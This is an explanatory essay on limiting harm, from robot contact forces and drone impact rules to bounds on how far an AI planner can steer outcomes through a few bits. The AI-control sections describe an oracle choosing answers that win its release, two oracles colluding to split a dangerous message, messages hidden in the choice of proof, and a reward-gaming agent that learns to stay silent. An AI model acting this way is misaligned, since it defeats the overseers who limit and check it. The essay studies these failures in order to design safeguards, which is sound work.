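Many factories keep their robots behind fences, but collaborative robots work beside people without them, so designers have to assume that the robot will sometimes hit or pinch someone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits for such contact at 29 places on the body in 2016, as ISO/TS 15066, and added them to its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, accidental contact may not go beyond the onset of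 pain, and even slight injuries are unacceptable.

Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the force and pressure at which pain begins, in a project for DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance. DGUV reports that they tested 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, at all 29 places on the body, in three rounds. They used an algometer, a machine that presses on the body with steadily increasing force. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes its plunger as small and angular. Vacuum mattresses kept the body part still, sensors recorded the force and the distribution of pressure, and the volunteer pressed a button as soon as it hurt. The standards committees then chose their limits from the spread of results, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015).

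This work produced pressure limits for slow clamping by a fairly sharp part of a robot. The limits for blunt contact came from older literature. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, points out that nobody had verified them in experiments on people. The institute has since tested more than 100 people, using a pendulum for impacts and an algometer for pinching, and calculated new limits for all 29 places. The volunteers in Mainz were healthy adults, so the pain limits may be too high for children or frail people.

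ISO's specification limits pressure as well as force because the same force can do more harm when concentrated on a small area. A push of 100 newtons produces 10 newtons per square centimetre over 10 square centimetres, but 200 through a corner of half a square centimetre. The specification also generally allows twice as much force in a brief impact as in a clamping contact, where the person can't move away.

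Engineers convert a force limit into an energy limit by treating the body as a spring, which stores F²/2k. Inmotion's *ISO/TS 15066 Body Region Force and Pressure Limits*, a supplier's guide, gives a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen and 150 for the skull. ISO/TS 15066 allows 110 newtons on the abdomen in steady contact and 220 in an impact, so an impact may deliver

220²/(2 × 10,000) = 2.4 joules.

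The same force on the skull would correspond to only 0.16 joules, because bone barely deforms. Slides from Fraunhofer IFF (2019) note that the specification doesn't allow any impacts to the head or neck.

The energy limit also limits speed. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms and the abdomen absorbs all its kinetic energy, ½mv² reaches 2.4 joules at about 0.7 metres per second. That is about half walking pace, fast enough to hand someone a part or load a machine. With a moving mass of 5 kilograms, the limit rises to almost 1 metre per second, so designers have a good reason to make these robots light.

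Designers still have to know which part of the body the robot might touch and the shape of the contact, so a factory that fits the arm with a blade needs a new assessment. There may be no simpler universal limit. KAN (2014), a German organization that represents occupational safety interests in standardization, reported on a study that looked for physical variables that would give useful limits for every kind of strain on every part of the body, but found none.

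### Drones that fly over people

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, did not allow small drones to fly over people without special permission under its 2016 rules. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) allows routine flights by drones that meet certain injury limits. One foot-pound is 1.356 joules, so the limits in joules are:

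- Category 1: the drone weighs no more than 250 grams, including everything it carries. There is no impact-energy figure to meet, as a study guide for pilots, MTSU's *Task E. Operations Over People*, explains.
- Category 2: an impact must cause less severe injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds, or 14.9 joules. The FAA requires this of the drone's design.
- Category 3: the comparison is with 25 foot-pounds, or 33.9 joules, under the eCFR's *§ 107.130 Category 3 operations*. In return for the higher limit, these drones may not fly over open-air crowds.

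The Category 2 and 3 limits apply to the injury a drone causes, not to its kinetic energy. A 1-kilogram drone reaches 14.9 joules at 5.5 metres per second, after falling only 1.5 metres. If it were perfectly rigid and hit someone squarely, it could transfer all that energy in an instant. If a drone bends or breaks apart, the impact lasts longer and spreads over a larger area, so the drone may pass with more kinetic energy. Virginia Tech has developed a procedure for testing drone impacts with crash dummies. A test method from ASTM, a standards organisation, compares the drone's results with those of a rigid object that strikes with a set energy.

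Rotor blades need a separate rule because a thin edge can cut skin with very little energy. All three categories prohibit exposed rotating parts that would lacerate a person. To explain the rule, the FAA (2021) compared it to how US road-safety regulators treated car windows. Those regulators had noted that cuts to the face can be disfiguring even though they rank as minor injuries.

An earlier task force on drone registration had started from a much cruder rule of thumb, that an object with 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30 per cent chance of killing someone it hits on the head. According to *Defining a Lowest Risk UAS Category* (2017), the link between energy and death came from very old estimates of how lethal shrapnel is. Shrapnel is small, hard and sharp, so the estimates are a doubtful guide to the danger from a plastic drone.

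Engineers have used figures of 2.4, 14.9, 33.9 and 80 joules for contact with a human body. The figures differ mostly because they refer to different harms, ranging from the onset of pain to death. The energy of an impact can be calculated, but people have to decide how much harm to accept. Under the FAA's limits, light drones can carry cameras over people, while a heavy delivery drone would have great difficulty qualifying for Category 2 or 3.

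### Motors under hostile control

In these examples, the danger comes from a single spark or collision, but a planner that controls a machine for hours can combine thousands of small actions, each within the limit. Control engineers have studied a similar problem, in which an attacker takes over a machine's controller and sends arbitrary commands. The attacker still can't make an actuator (a motor, heater or valve) exceed its maximum output. Engineers call the set of states the machine can get into under these conditions the reachable set.

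It is easy to calculate for a system with one variable. Let x be the temperature of a flask above room temperature, and u the number of degrees that a hotplate adds in a minute. Without heating, the flask keeps a fraction a of its excess temperature each minute, so

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k), where |u(k)| ≤ U.

If the flask starts at room temperature, then after k minutes

|x(k)| ≤ U·(1 + |a| + |a|² + … + |a|^(k−1)).

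If |a| is less than 1, the system is stable, and however long the series gets, its sum stays below 1/(1 − |a|). So

|x(k)| < U/(1 − |a|) for every k.

Suppose the flask keeps 90 per cent of its excess temperature over the room each minute and the hotplate adds at most 6 degrees. The flask never gets more than 60 degrees above the room, so in a room at 20 °C it stays below 80 °C, the limit in the laboratory's safety specification. This holds for every sequence of commands. An attacker who keeps the hotplate at full power can bring the flask as close to 80 °C as they like, so no limit below 80 °C could be guaranteed.

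Engineers can also work backwards from a dangerous temperature to a limit on the heater. To keep the flask below 75 °C, they can restrict the hotplate to 5.5 degrees a minute. Heating the flask to 70 °C then takes about 23 minutes instead of 17.

Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, extended this to linear systems with many variables and several actuators. The exact reachable set is then too hard to compute, so they look for an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that is sure to contain it. They define a score V that is zero at the starting state and grows with distance from it, and require that at every step

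V(k+1) ≤ c·V(k) + (1 − c)·m,

where m is the number of actuators and c is a number between 0 and 1. V starts at zero, so it can never exceed m, and the states with V ≤ m form the ellipsoid. A computer searches for the smallest one. A second calculation tightens the actuator limits until the ellipsoid no longer overlaps any dangerous state, while leaving the limits as generous as it can.

The main example is a simulated convoy of three vehicles travelling 1 metre apart at 60 kilometres an hour. Each vehicle had a cruise control that used its own radar, plus a second controller that received data over a wireless network. An attacker took over the second controller after 25 seconds. When that controller was limited to accelerations of about 1 metre per second squared, two of the vehicles crashed. The calculation gave new limits of roughly 0.2 metres per second squared. Under these limits the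 same attack caused no crash, but the convoy took longer to settle at the right speed.

The reduction is severe, a factor of four to six, and adding more dangerous regions tightens the limits further. In a smaller example with two actuators, adding a second dangerous region cut the limits on the squares of the inputs from 7.54 and 5.14 to 1.77 and 0.76. The ellipsoids don't seem to overestimate the reachable states by much, since 10,000 simulated runs filled most of the one that Kafash and colleagues checked. Their guarantee for the convoy also assumes that the radar-based cruise control keeps working. Without it, an attacker could give two vehicles slightly different speeds and wait for them to collide, however small the limit on acceleration.

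*Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) combines actuator limits with attack detection. The limits restrict what an attacker can add to the normal commands, and the attacker must also keep the probability of detection below a chosen value. A recent review, *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), lists what a certificate should specify, including limits on the input's size and rate of change, how long the actuator may stay at its limit, and whether the guarantee covers the computed command or the input the machine actually receives. The difference between command and received input mattered in the maze experiment, where the power at a robot's wrist sometimes exceeded a limit that its software nominally enforced.

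### When the model leaves out something unstable

The limit of 80 °C depends on the flask losing a tenth of its excess heat every minute. Suppose the chemists' model omits a reaction in the flask that gives off more heat as it gets warmer. If the reaction adds 0.15 degrees a minute for each degree above room temperature, the true value of a is 0.9 + 0.15, or 1.05, and the flask gets hotter even with the hotplate off. Starting 1 degree above room temperature, it would be about 130 degrees above after 100 minutes, unless the liquid boiled or the reagents ran out first.

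No positive limit on the hotplate prevents this, since even slight heating is enough to start it. Kafash and colleagues note that the reachable set is unbounded whenever the uncontrolled system is unstable. The energy balance from the previous section still holds, because it counts the reaction's energy as part of the available storage, but whoever calculates it must know about the reaction.

A tight limit can even increase the danger. Suppose the same device can also cool the flask, by up to 6 degrees a minute. At x degrees above room temperature, the flask gains 0.05x degrees a minute, so the device can bring it back from anything less than 120 degrees above room temperature. If engineers cut the limit to 1 degree a minute to restrain an attacker, an honest controller can bring the flask back only from less than 20 degrees above room temperature.

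Robust control, the branch of control engineering that deals with inaccurate models, can allow for some omissions in advance. Suppose something outside the model also heats or cools the flask, and engineers know only that its largest effect, in degrees per minute, is at most δ times the largest temperature excess so far. In the model, an input of up to 1 degree a minute produces an excess of at most 10 degrees, so the flask has a gain of 10. If M is the largest excess over any period, then M ≤ 10·(6 + δ·M), which rearranges to M ≤ 60/(1 − 10δ) if 10δ is less than 1. This is a simple case of the small-gain theorem, which states that two stable systems connected in a loop remain stable if the product of their gains is less than 1. With δ = 0.05, the flask stays within 120 degrees of room temperature, whether the omitted effect is a draught, a slow reaction or something nobody has thought of.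 With δ = 0.1 there is no bound, and the runaway reaction has a δ of 0.15. Engineers can therefore apply the theorem without identifying the omitted variable, but they still need a reason to believe that its effect is small.

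## How far can a planner steer the world through a limited number of bits?

Limits on energy, force and speed do little to restrict what a planner achieves by sending messages, such as telling chemists which of 1,024 compounds to make next. Engineers can limit this influence by restricting how far the planner's choices may differ from those of a harmless source of messages, such as a random number generator. They can then bound how much more likely the planner makes any event than the source would, without modelling what the chemists do with the message. The bound depends on how safe the source is and on how the engineers measure the difference.

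### Counting messages

Suppose the planner can affect the world only by sending one of 2ᵏ messages, so its bit budget is k. Let h(m, w) be the probability of some harmful event when the message is m and the world is in state w. A random number generator that gives every message the same chance would cause the event in state w with probability

r(w) = [Σ h(m, w)] / 2ᵏ,

where the sum covers all the messages. The planner may instead choose the most harmful one. But a single term in a sum of non-negative numbers can't exceed the total, so for any message m

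h(m, w) ≤ 2ᵏ·r(w).

This holds in every state, so it also holds on average over the states, even if the planner knows exactly which state the world is in:

P(harm with the planner) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(harm with a random message).

If a random 10-bit message has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fire, a planner that chooses the message can raise that chance to at most 1,024 in a billion, or about one in a million. This factor grows quickly with more messages. Three messages use 30 bits, so if three random messages together still had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fire, the bound would be 1.07, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. A video game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second takes in 36 million bits in an hour. Any outcome a player can guarantee in that hour must have at least a 1 in 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of happening under random key presses, which rules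 out almost nothing.

Even with 10 bits, multiplying the average harm probability by the number of messages only gives the sum of the messages' harm probabilities. If one of the 1,024 compounds is certain to explode when the chemists dry it, that sum is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous. The random baseline is then at least 1 in 1,024, so picking one compound an hour at random would cause an explosion about every 43 days. Anyone who knows that the baseline is one in a billion therefore already knows that none of the messages is very dangerous on average.

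The bound is more informative when the danger of a message depends on the state of the laboratory. Suppose each compound is dangerous only under its own condition, such as a leak from a particular bottle. Each condition has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, and no two occur together. A compound chosen at random then has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm. A planner that wants to cause harm and can see which condition holds can name the matching compound whenever there is one, which raises the chance of harm to 1,024 in a billion. By the counting bound, no planner can raise it further, however knowledgeable or clever it is.

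### Quantilizers

Random choices are a poor standard for a planner that should be useful, since most of the 1,024 compounds may be worthless. Engineers can use a different harmless source, such as the chemists' own choices. The reference distribution R gives the probability of each output a if that source replaced the planner. A likelihood-ratio cap then limits how strongly the planner may favour any output:

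P(a) ≤ L·R(a) for every a,

where P is the planner's distribution and L is the cap.

Jessica Taylor proposed a planner of this kind, called a quantilizer, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A q-quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the reference distribution R, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to R. In the laboratory, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose among the best tenth of what the chemists might have chosen. Because it samples from a tenth of the distribution, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under R.

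Now let c(a) be the expected cost of action a, which can be any non-negative function. Since P(a) ≤ R(a)/q,

Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ R(a)·c(a).

The expected cost of the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the reference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives this factor as 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. The designer never has to write down c. If solvent fires cost the laboratory an average of £2 per experiment when the chemists choose, they cost an average of at most £20 with a 0.1-quantilizer, even if nobody has thought of solvent vapour.

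Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best possible planner with this guarantee. Suppose a designer wants the cost to be at most 1/q times the baseline for every possible cost function. For each action a, one such function is positive only at a, so the planner can't choose a with probability above R(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap by raising the probabilities of the best actions to the cap and dropping the rest.

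With a uniform reference over 1,024 messages and q = 1/1,024, the quantilizer always picks the best message and the factor is 1,024, as in the counting bound. Engineers can get almost the same protection with any reference by drawing N outputs from the harmless source and letting the planner pick one, which takes log₂ N bits. The planner can cause harm only if at least one of the N outputs is harmful, so the probability of harm is at most N times the baseline.

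*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is probably safe, but a determined search might find the rotten one. The comparison also suggests that as a designer lowers q, performance seems to improve while the danger grows unnoticed until the system fails, possibly all at once.

### When the quantilizer guarantee fails

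The theorem covers costs, which are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the designer's true goal into an explicit score and an unknown remainder, and assumes only that the demonstrators do acceptably on the remainder on average. If the remainder has a known upper limit, such as zero, quantilization gives the best guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, quantilization still gives a guarantee, but either copying the demonstrators or maximizing the explicit score gives a better one. If it has no limit in either direction, quantilization gives no guarantee, because the demonstrators might be doing great harm with some actions and equally great good with others, and a quantilizer could keep the harmful actions while dropping the good ones. In that case, only copying the demonstrators is sure to do as well as they do.

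Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned its score for leaning forward, though the designer wanted it to move forward and stay upright. In all three tasks, agents that maximized the score exploited it and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the theorem applied. Real quantilizers learn from a limited set of demonstrations and only approximate the distribution in the theorem, so the guarantee may not carry over to them exactly.

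Repeated choices cause a different problem. Suppose the reference picks two numbers between 0 and 1 at random, and the planner's score is their sum. If the planner picks each number from the top eighth, both are always above 0.875. Under the reference, this happens only once in 64 times, so any harm that requires two such numbers becomes 64 times as likely. If the planner instead picks from the top eighth of all pairs, no harm becomes more than 8 times as likely.

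In the laboratory, a planner that picks from the top half of the chemists' choices 24 times a day can make a particular sequence 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as likely. Expected harm can still no more than double if the harms from separate experiments simply add up. But they don't if, for example, two compounds react with each other on the storage shelf. To cover such cases, the designer has to apply the cap to the whole sequence.

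### Why steps that the model omits don't matter

A message from the planner may pass through many hands and machines before anything happens. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, showed that the planner's influence, measured in bits, can't grow along the way. He measured it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the planner's distribution and the reference:

D(P‖R) = Σ P(a)·log₂[P(a)/R(a)].

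Here, the divergence is the number of bits of optimization. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots, and someone tilts the box so that it is equally likely to end up in any of four of them. Each of those four slots is now four times as likely as before, so the divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

Let A be the planner's output and M anything that happens later, such as whether the laboratory burns down. The proof compares what happens when the planner chooses A with what happens when the reference source does:

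1. The divergence for A and M together is the divergence for A, plus the average divergence between the two distributions of M once A is known.
2. The world responds to a given message in the same way whoever sent it, so the second part is zero. The divergence for A and M together is therefore just the divergence for A.
3. The same total is also the divergence for M, plus the average divergence for A once M is known. A divergence is never negative, so the total is at least the divergence for M.
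4. Therefore D(M) ≤ D(A).

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Suppose the planner always names the same compound, which amounts to 10 bits of optimization relative to a uniform reference. If the chemists make a random compound instead half the time, the compound they make carries only about 4 bits of optimization.

The proof doesn't depend on how the world turns A into M, so the inequality holds even if a leaking bottle, a chemist's mistake or a chain reaction comes between them and nobody anticipated it. A likelihood-ratio cap also holds when intermediate steps are left out of the analysis. The probability of M under the planner is Σ P(a)·P(M|a). Since each P(a) is at most L·R(a), this sum is at most L times the probability of M under the reference.

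The result holds only if the world responds the same way to both sources. Step 2 fails if the chemists double-check suggestions from a random number generator but trust the planner's, or if the planner can influence the chemists through a side channel.

The inequality can fail when the planner can observe the world. Suppose a lock opens with one of 1,024 codes, which changes at random every day, and the planner sees each day's code and sends it. Over many days the planner's messages look random, so they show zero bits of optimization. Yet the lock opens every time, compared with once in 1,024 times for random messages, which is 10 bits of optimization. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) uses a similar example, in which the world copies the rest of the planner's output to the target if the first part matches a secret key. The inequality still holds if the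 engineers measure the planner's output separately for each state of the world, because on any given day the planner is certain to send one particular code, which is also 10 bits.

Bits of optimization measure only how unlikely a result was under the reference. Making an event certain takes one bit if it had an even chance of happening, whether the event is a spilled flask or an explosion. A short piece of code that starts a stronger AI system might also take few bits.

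### Capping the ratio or capping the average

A cap on KL divergence sounds like a likelihood-ratio cap, since a ratio of 2 corresponds to one bit. For rare events the two are very different. Suppose an event has probability p under the reference and the planner raises it to x. The least divergence this requires is

x·log₂(x/p) + (1 − x)·log₂[(1 − x)/(1 − p)].

Setting this equal to 1 bit with p at one in a billion gives x ≈ 0.042. The planner can make a one-in-a-billion event happen about 4 per cent of the time, roughly 42 million times as often as before. This is possible because KL divergence is an average. The planner copies the reference the other 96 per cent of the time, which uses almost none of its budget and leaves nearly all of it for the rare event.

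The table includes a third measure, chi-squared divergence, which averages the square of the relative change in probability, [P(a)/R(a) − 1]², under the reference.

| Cap | Highest probability of a one-in-a-billion event | Highest probability of a one-in-a-billion-billion event |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 2 | 2 in a billion | 2 in a billion billion |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | about 3 in 100,000 | about 1 in a billion |
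| KL divergence of 1 bit | about 4% | about 2% |

Making the event a billion times rarer only halves the probability the planner can give it under the KL cap. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that, in general, an action with a small probability δ can rise to roughly 1/log(1/δ) under a fixed KL cap, but only to about √δ under a chi-squared cap. A KL cap would have to be less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit to keep the probability of a one-in-a-billion event below one in a million.

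A KL cap at least prevents the planner from doing anything the reference source would never do, because raising a probability from zero takes infinite divergence. A cap of 0.01 on total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, would allow the planner to do such things up to 1 per cent of the time.

Strict caps make a planner less useful. Russo studied a training method that copies only the actions from successful attempts. If half of all attempts succeed, the method can at most double an action's probability, so it has a built-in ratio cap. In one example, an agent chooses at random between an option that works 49.5 per cent of the time and one that works 50.5 per cent of the time. One round of training raises its success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, which is only 1 per cent of the gain it would get from always choosing the better option.

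Companies that train language models usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the model's reward, and this can be safer than a KL cap. If λ is the size of the penalty and r(a) the reward, *SAGE* (2026) gives the best possible distribution as

P(a) = R(a)·e^(r(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, Z is at least 1, so no output becomes more than e^(maximum/λ) times as likely. The penalty then works as a ratio cap. With a maximum reward of 0.69λ the cap is 2, but with a maximum of 20λ it is about 485 million. This also assumes that training finds the exact optimum.

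*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies a ratio limit to training. It groups possible AI predictors by how well they fit the training data. If training never multiplies the share of dangerous predictors within a group by more than a constant, the overall share stays below that constant times the largest share any group had at the start.

### Heavy tails

KL limits are weakest when extreme outcomes are fairly common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Human heights are light-tailed, while earthquake losses are usually considered heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under the reference, a planner can make the quantity's average arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

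The proof shifts a small amount of probability to very high scores. Suppose the chance that a score exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1, so that the average score is 2. The planner raises the chance of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. These rare scores add at least 100 to the average, and the KL divergence is only about 0.0025 bits. If the planner instead raises the chance of a score above a billion to one in 10 million, it gains the same 100 with a divergence of less than 0.000004 bits. Using ever higher scores makes the divergence as small as we like for any chosen gain, so no KL cap above zero limits the average score.

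Kwa and colleagues studied what this means for training language models with human feedback. A reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model learns to produce text that the reward model scores highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The score is the text's true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, some language models get an enormous score while staying very close to the original and producing text that is no better. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

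Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. Scores for 30,000 random strings and for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked mostly light-tailed, although one plot was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. Outputting the best example 1 per cent of the time would take about 19 bits of divergence but raise the average score by less than 0.03. They expect that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. They add that a bounded reward avoids the problem, and that a real training run may not reach the bad solutions even if they exist.

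The same theorem applies if the heavy-tailed quantity is damage instead of a score. A KL cap then puts no limit on the planner's expected damage, while a likelihood-ratio cap of L limits it to L times the reference's expected damage, however heavy the tail. That is a strong reason to prefer ratio caps for safety, though the reference's expected damage is hard to estimate when most of it comes from disasters that haven't happened yet.

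El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also found, independently, that the tail of the error distribution determines whether optimizing an imperfect measure does harm (*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). Both results on the benefits of light tails assumed that the error is independent of the true goal, which is rarely realistic. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in two cases (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*). They modelled optimization as keeping only outcomes whose score exceeds a threshold, and then raised the threshold.

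When goal and error follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving even if the two are correlated. In one constructed example, the error is instead heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. Stronger optimization then drives the goal towards its minimum of zero, which is worse than with independent errors, where optimization was merely useless. The goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², doubling the threshold divides the goal by about 4, and if it falls as 1/x³, by about 8. The example shows that the tail alone doesn't determine how much harm optimization does.

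### Who picks the reference distribution?

Each of these bounds compares the planner's output with a reference distribution, and the mathematics works for any choice of reference. In a discussion of Wentworth's result, one reader objected to treating random key presses as the natural reference for a video game. The reader argued that the game receives no key presses if the player walks away, so the reference should be a string of zeros. Any other output would then have infinite KL divergence and an infinite likelihood ratio, so a planner under any finite cap could only stay idle. A uniform reference has the opposite problem, because it gives some probability to every dangerous message.

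*Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews a different measure, proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, based on how unlikely an outcome at least as good would have been by default. Achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as 2 bits, because the chance of doing at least that well is a quarter. This measure also requires a default distribution. A commenter on the review argued that finding the right one is the entire problem, because it amounts to knowing which things are easy. Getting a taco is much easier in Berkeley than in a desert, but nobody can express that difference in bits without already knowing a lot about both places.

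For safety, the reference has to be a source that people have reason to trust, but it needn't be natural or unique. Human behaviour is the usual candidate. Designers can rarely write down the probabilities of human choices, so they train an imitator. If the imitator were perfect and people were predictable, it would put nearly all its probability on one compound and leave the planner nothing to choose. An imperfect imitator is more dangerous. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that an imitator may give a small probability to something the trusted people would never do. A planner can then stay close to the imitator while its behaviour is infinitely far from theirs.

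They prove that this happens even with an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is another that behaves identically until some event first happens, and then pursues the planner's reward regardless of the consequences. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it starts with 2^(−Δ) times as much weight. Because the two programs make the same predictions until the event happens, earlier data cannot change their relative weights. After the event, the planner can behave like the second program while diverging from the imitator by about Δ bits. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, Δ may be small.

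The choice between KL and ratio caps also matters here. Suppose Δ is 100. A KL cap of 10 bits lets the planner switch about 10 per cent of the time, while a ratio cap of 2¹⁰ limits the chance of switching to about 2¹⁰ times the imitator's probability of switching, or about one in 2⁹⁰.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An ordinary language model played the student and also served as the reference. The agent had a total KL budget of either 14 or 29 bits for each conversation. With 29 bits, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used most of the budget. After that, the reference model also predicted more silence, so continuing used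 very little more of it. With 14 bits, the agent did this less reliably.

A 14-bit budget corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Another language model rated the reference's transcripts above the 14-bit agent's 85 per cent of the time. With a total budget of 29 bits, the agent was silent in a larger share of its turns when conversations were longer, although its budget per word was smaller. Designers should therefore set the bit limit for the whole conversation.

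Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the human data assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates the chance of an action, so a KL or ratio cap against it is at least as strict as the same cap against the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the planner might have to ask for help often.

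The laboratory could avoid imitation by having the chemists independently propose eight compounds, each in their usual way, and letting the planner choose one. The chemists themselves would then be the reference, and the planner would have 3 bits. Its fire risk would be at most eight times theirs, as long as they handled its choices as they would their own. Suppose they have made 8,760 choices in the past year, one an hour, without a fire. If conditions stay the same and the risk of each choice is independent of the others, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the risk per choice is below 1 in 2,920. The planner's risk is then below 1 in 365 per choice, which at 24 choices a day would still allow a fire about every 15 days.

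## How could an AI system be built to emit only a few bits?

Engineers could make the AI planner choose from a short list of answers. If chemists propose eight compounds and the planner can only pick one of them, it sends at most 3 bits. Most requests need longer answers. A recipe for making the compound might fill a page of 3,000 characters, which takes 24,000 bits in the usual 8-bit code. Engineers could also let the planner give long answers but leave it almost no choice about what they contain.

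### A list of allowed answers

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It could still do harm if its answers persuaded people to give it more control. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, and release earns it more reward than anything else. If it were free to choose any output, it would therefore choose one that leads to its release.

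A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list L of allowed answers, and its designers make sure that nothing on the list could lead to the oracle's release. The simplest list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allow only messages shorter than K. If K is 11 bits, the oracle can use 10 bits, enough to name one of 1,024 compounds.

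The obvious risk is that the designers overestimate K. Length alone is also a poor guide to a message's danger, because its effect depends on what people have agreed to do with it. For example, if compound 613 is explosive, the number 613 is dangerous when a laboratory uses it to choose a compound, but not when it is printed on a raffle ticket. An estimate of K for one use may therefore not hold for another.

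A short answer can also make itself come true. Suppose the list contains companies, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R = (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it named, so the best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. But investors may buy the shares because the oracle named them. Good questions are those whose best answer would have been the same if the oracle had said nothing.

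Some answers are hard to judge even afterwards, such as which research project to fund. People could fund both the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The chemists could likewise make a random compound alongside each one the oracle chooses, though they would have to make twice as many.

### Two safe answers can be dangerous together

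The low-bandwidth oracle's reward must be episodic, which means the oracle optimizes only for the reward for its next answer. An oracle that also optimized for later rewards could send a series of answers that are each harmless but together form a dangerous message.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example with two oracles. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle has only 32 possible messages, all of them safe, but together they can send 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and one of these may lead to their release. If so, each oracle can send its half of that combination, and both gain more than they would by answering honestly.

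The arrangement is safe if people can check and reward the first answer before they ask for the second. The chemists could sort the compounds into 32 families of 32. The first oracle names a family, and the chemists test a few of its members to see whether it is promising. They then reward the first oracle, shut it down and ask the second to choose within the family. If the compounds were in random order, the first oracle's 5 bits would mean nothing by themselves, so the chemists could not check them.

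Episodic reward removes a motive for combining answers, but only if the oracle optimizes for nothing beyond the current answer. Designers can't be sure that training with this reward will produce such a system. The counting bound holds whatever the oracle optimizes for, but in this example the engineers would have to apply it to all 10 bits, which gives a factor of 1,024 instead of 32.

### Proving that only one answer is correct

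Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI have proposed a way to accept long answers while leaving the AI system at most one bit of choice. It works like this:

1. People write a specification φ that the answer must meet.
2. The AI system submits an answer x, a proof that x meets φ, and a proof that nothing else does: for every y, if y meets φ, then y = x.
3. A simple, trusted program checks both proofs.
4. If both are valid, the users receive x. If not, they receive a standard refusal.

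The system can only decide whether the users get x or the refusal, even if x is a thousand pages long. But the users must not see the proofs, because a theorem usually has many proofs and the system could hide a message in its choice among them.

Some laboratory questions have a unique answer. If the chemists have a formula for predicting yield, only one of the 1,024 compounds has the highest predicted yield, unless there is a tie. A request for a recipe can have more than one good answer, because stirring for 30 minutes may work as well as stirring for 31.

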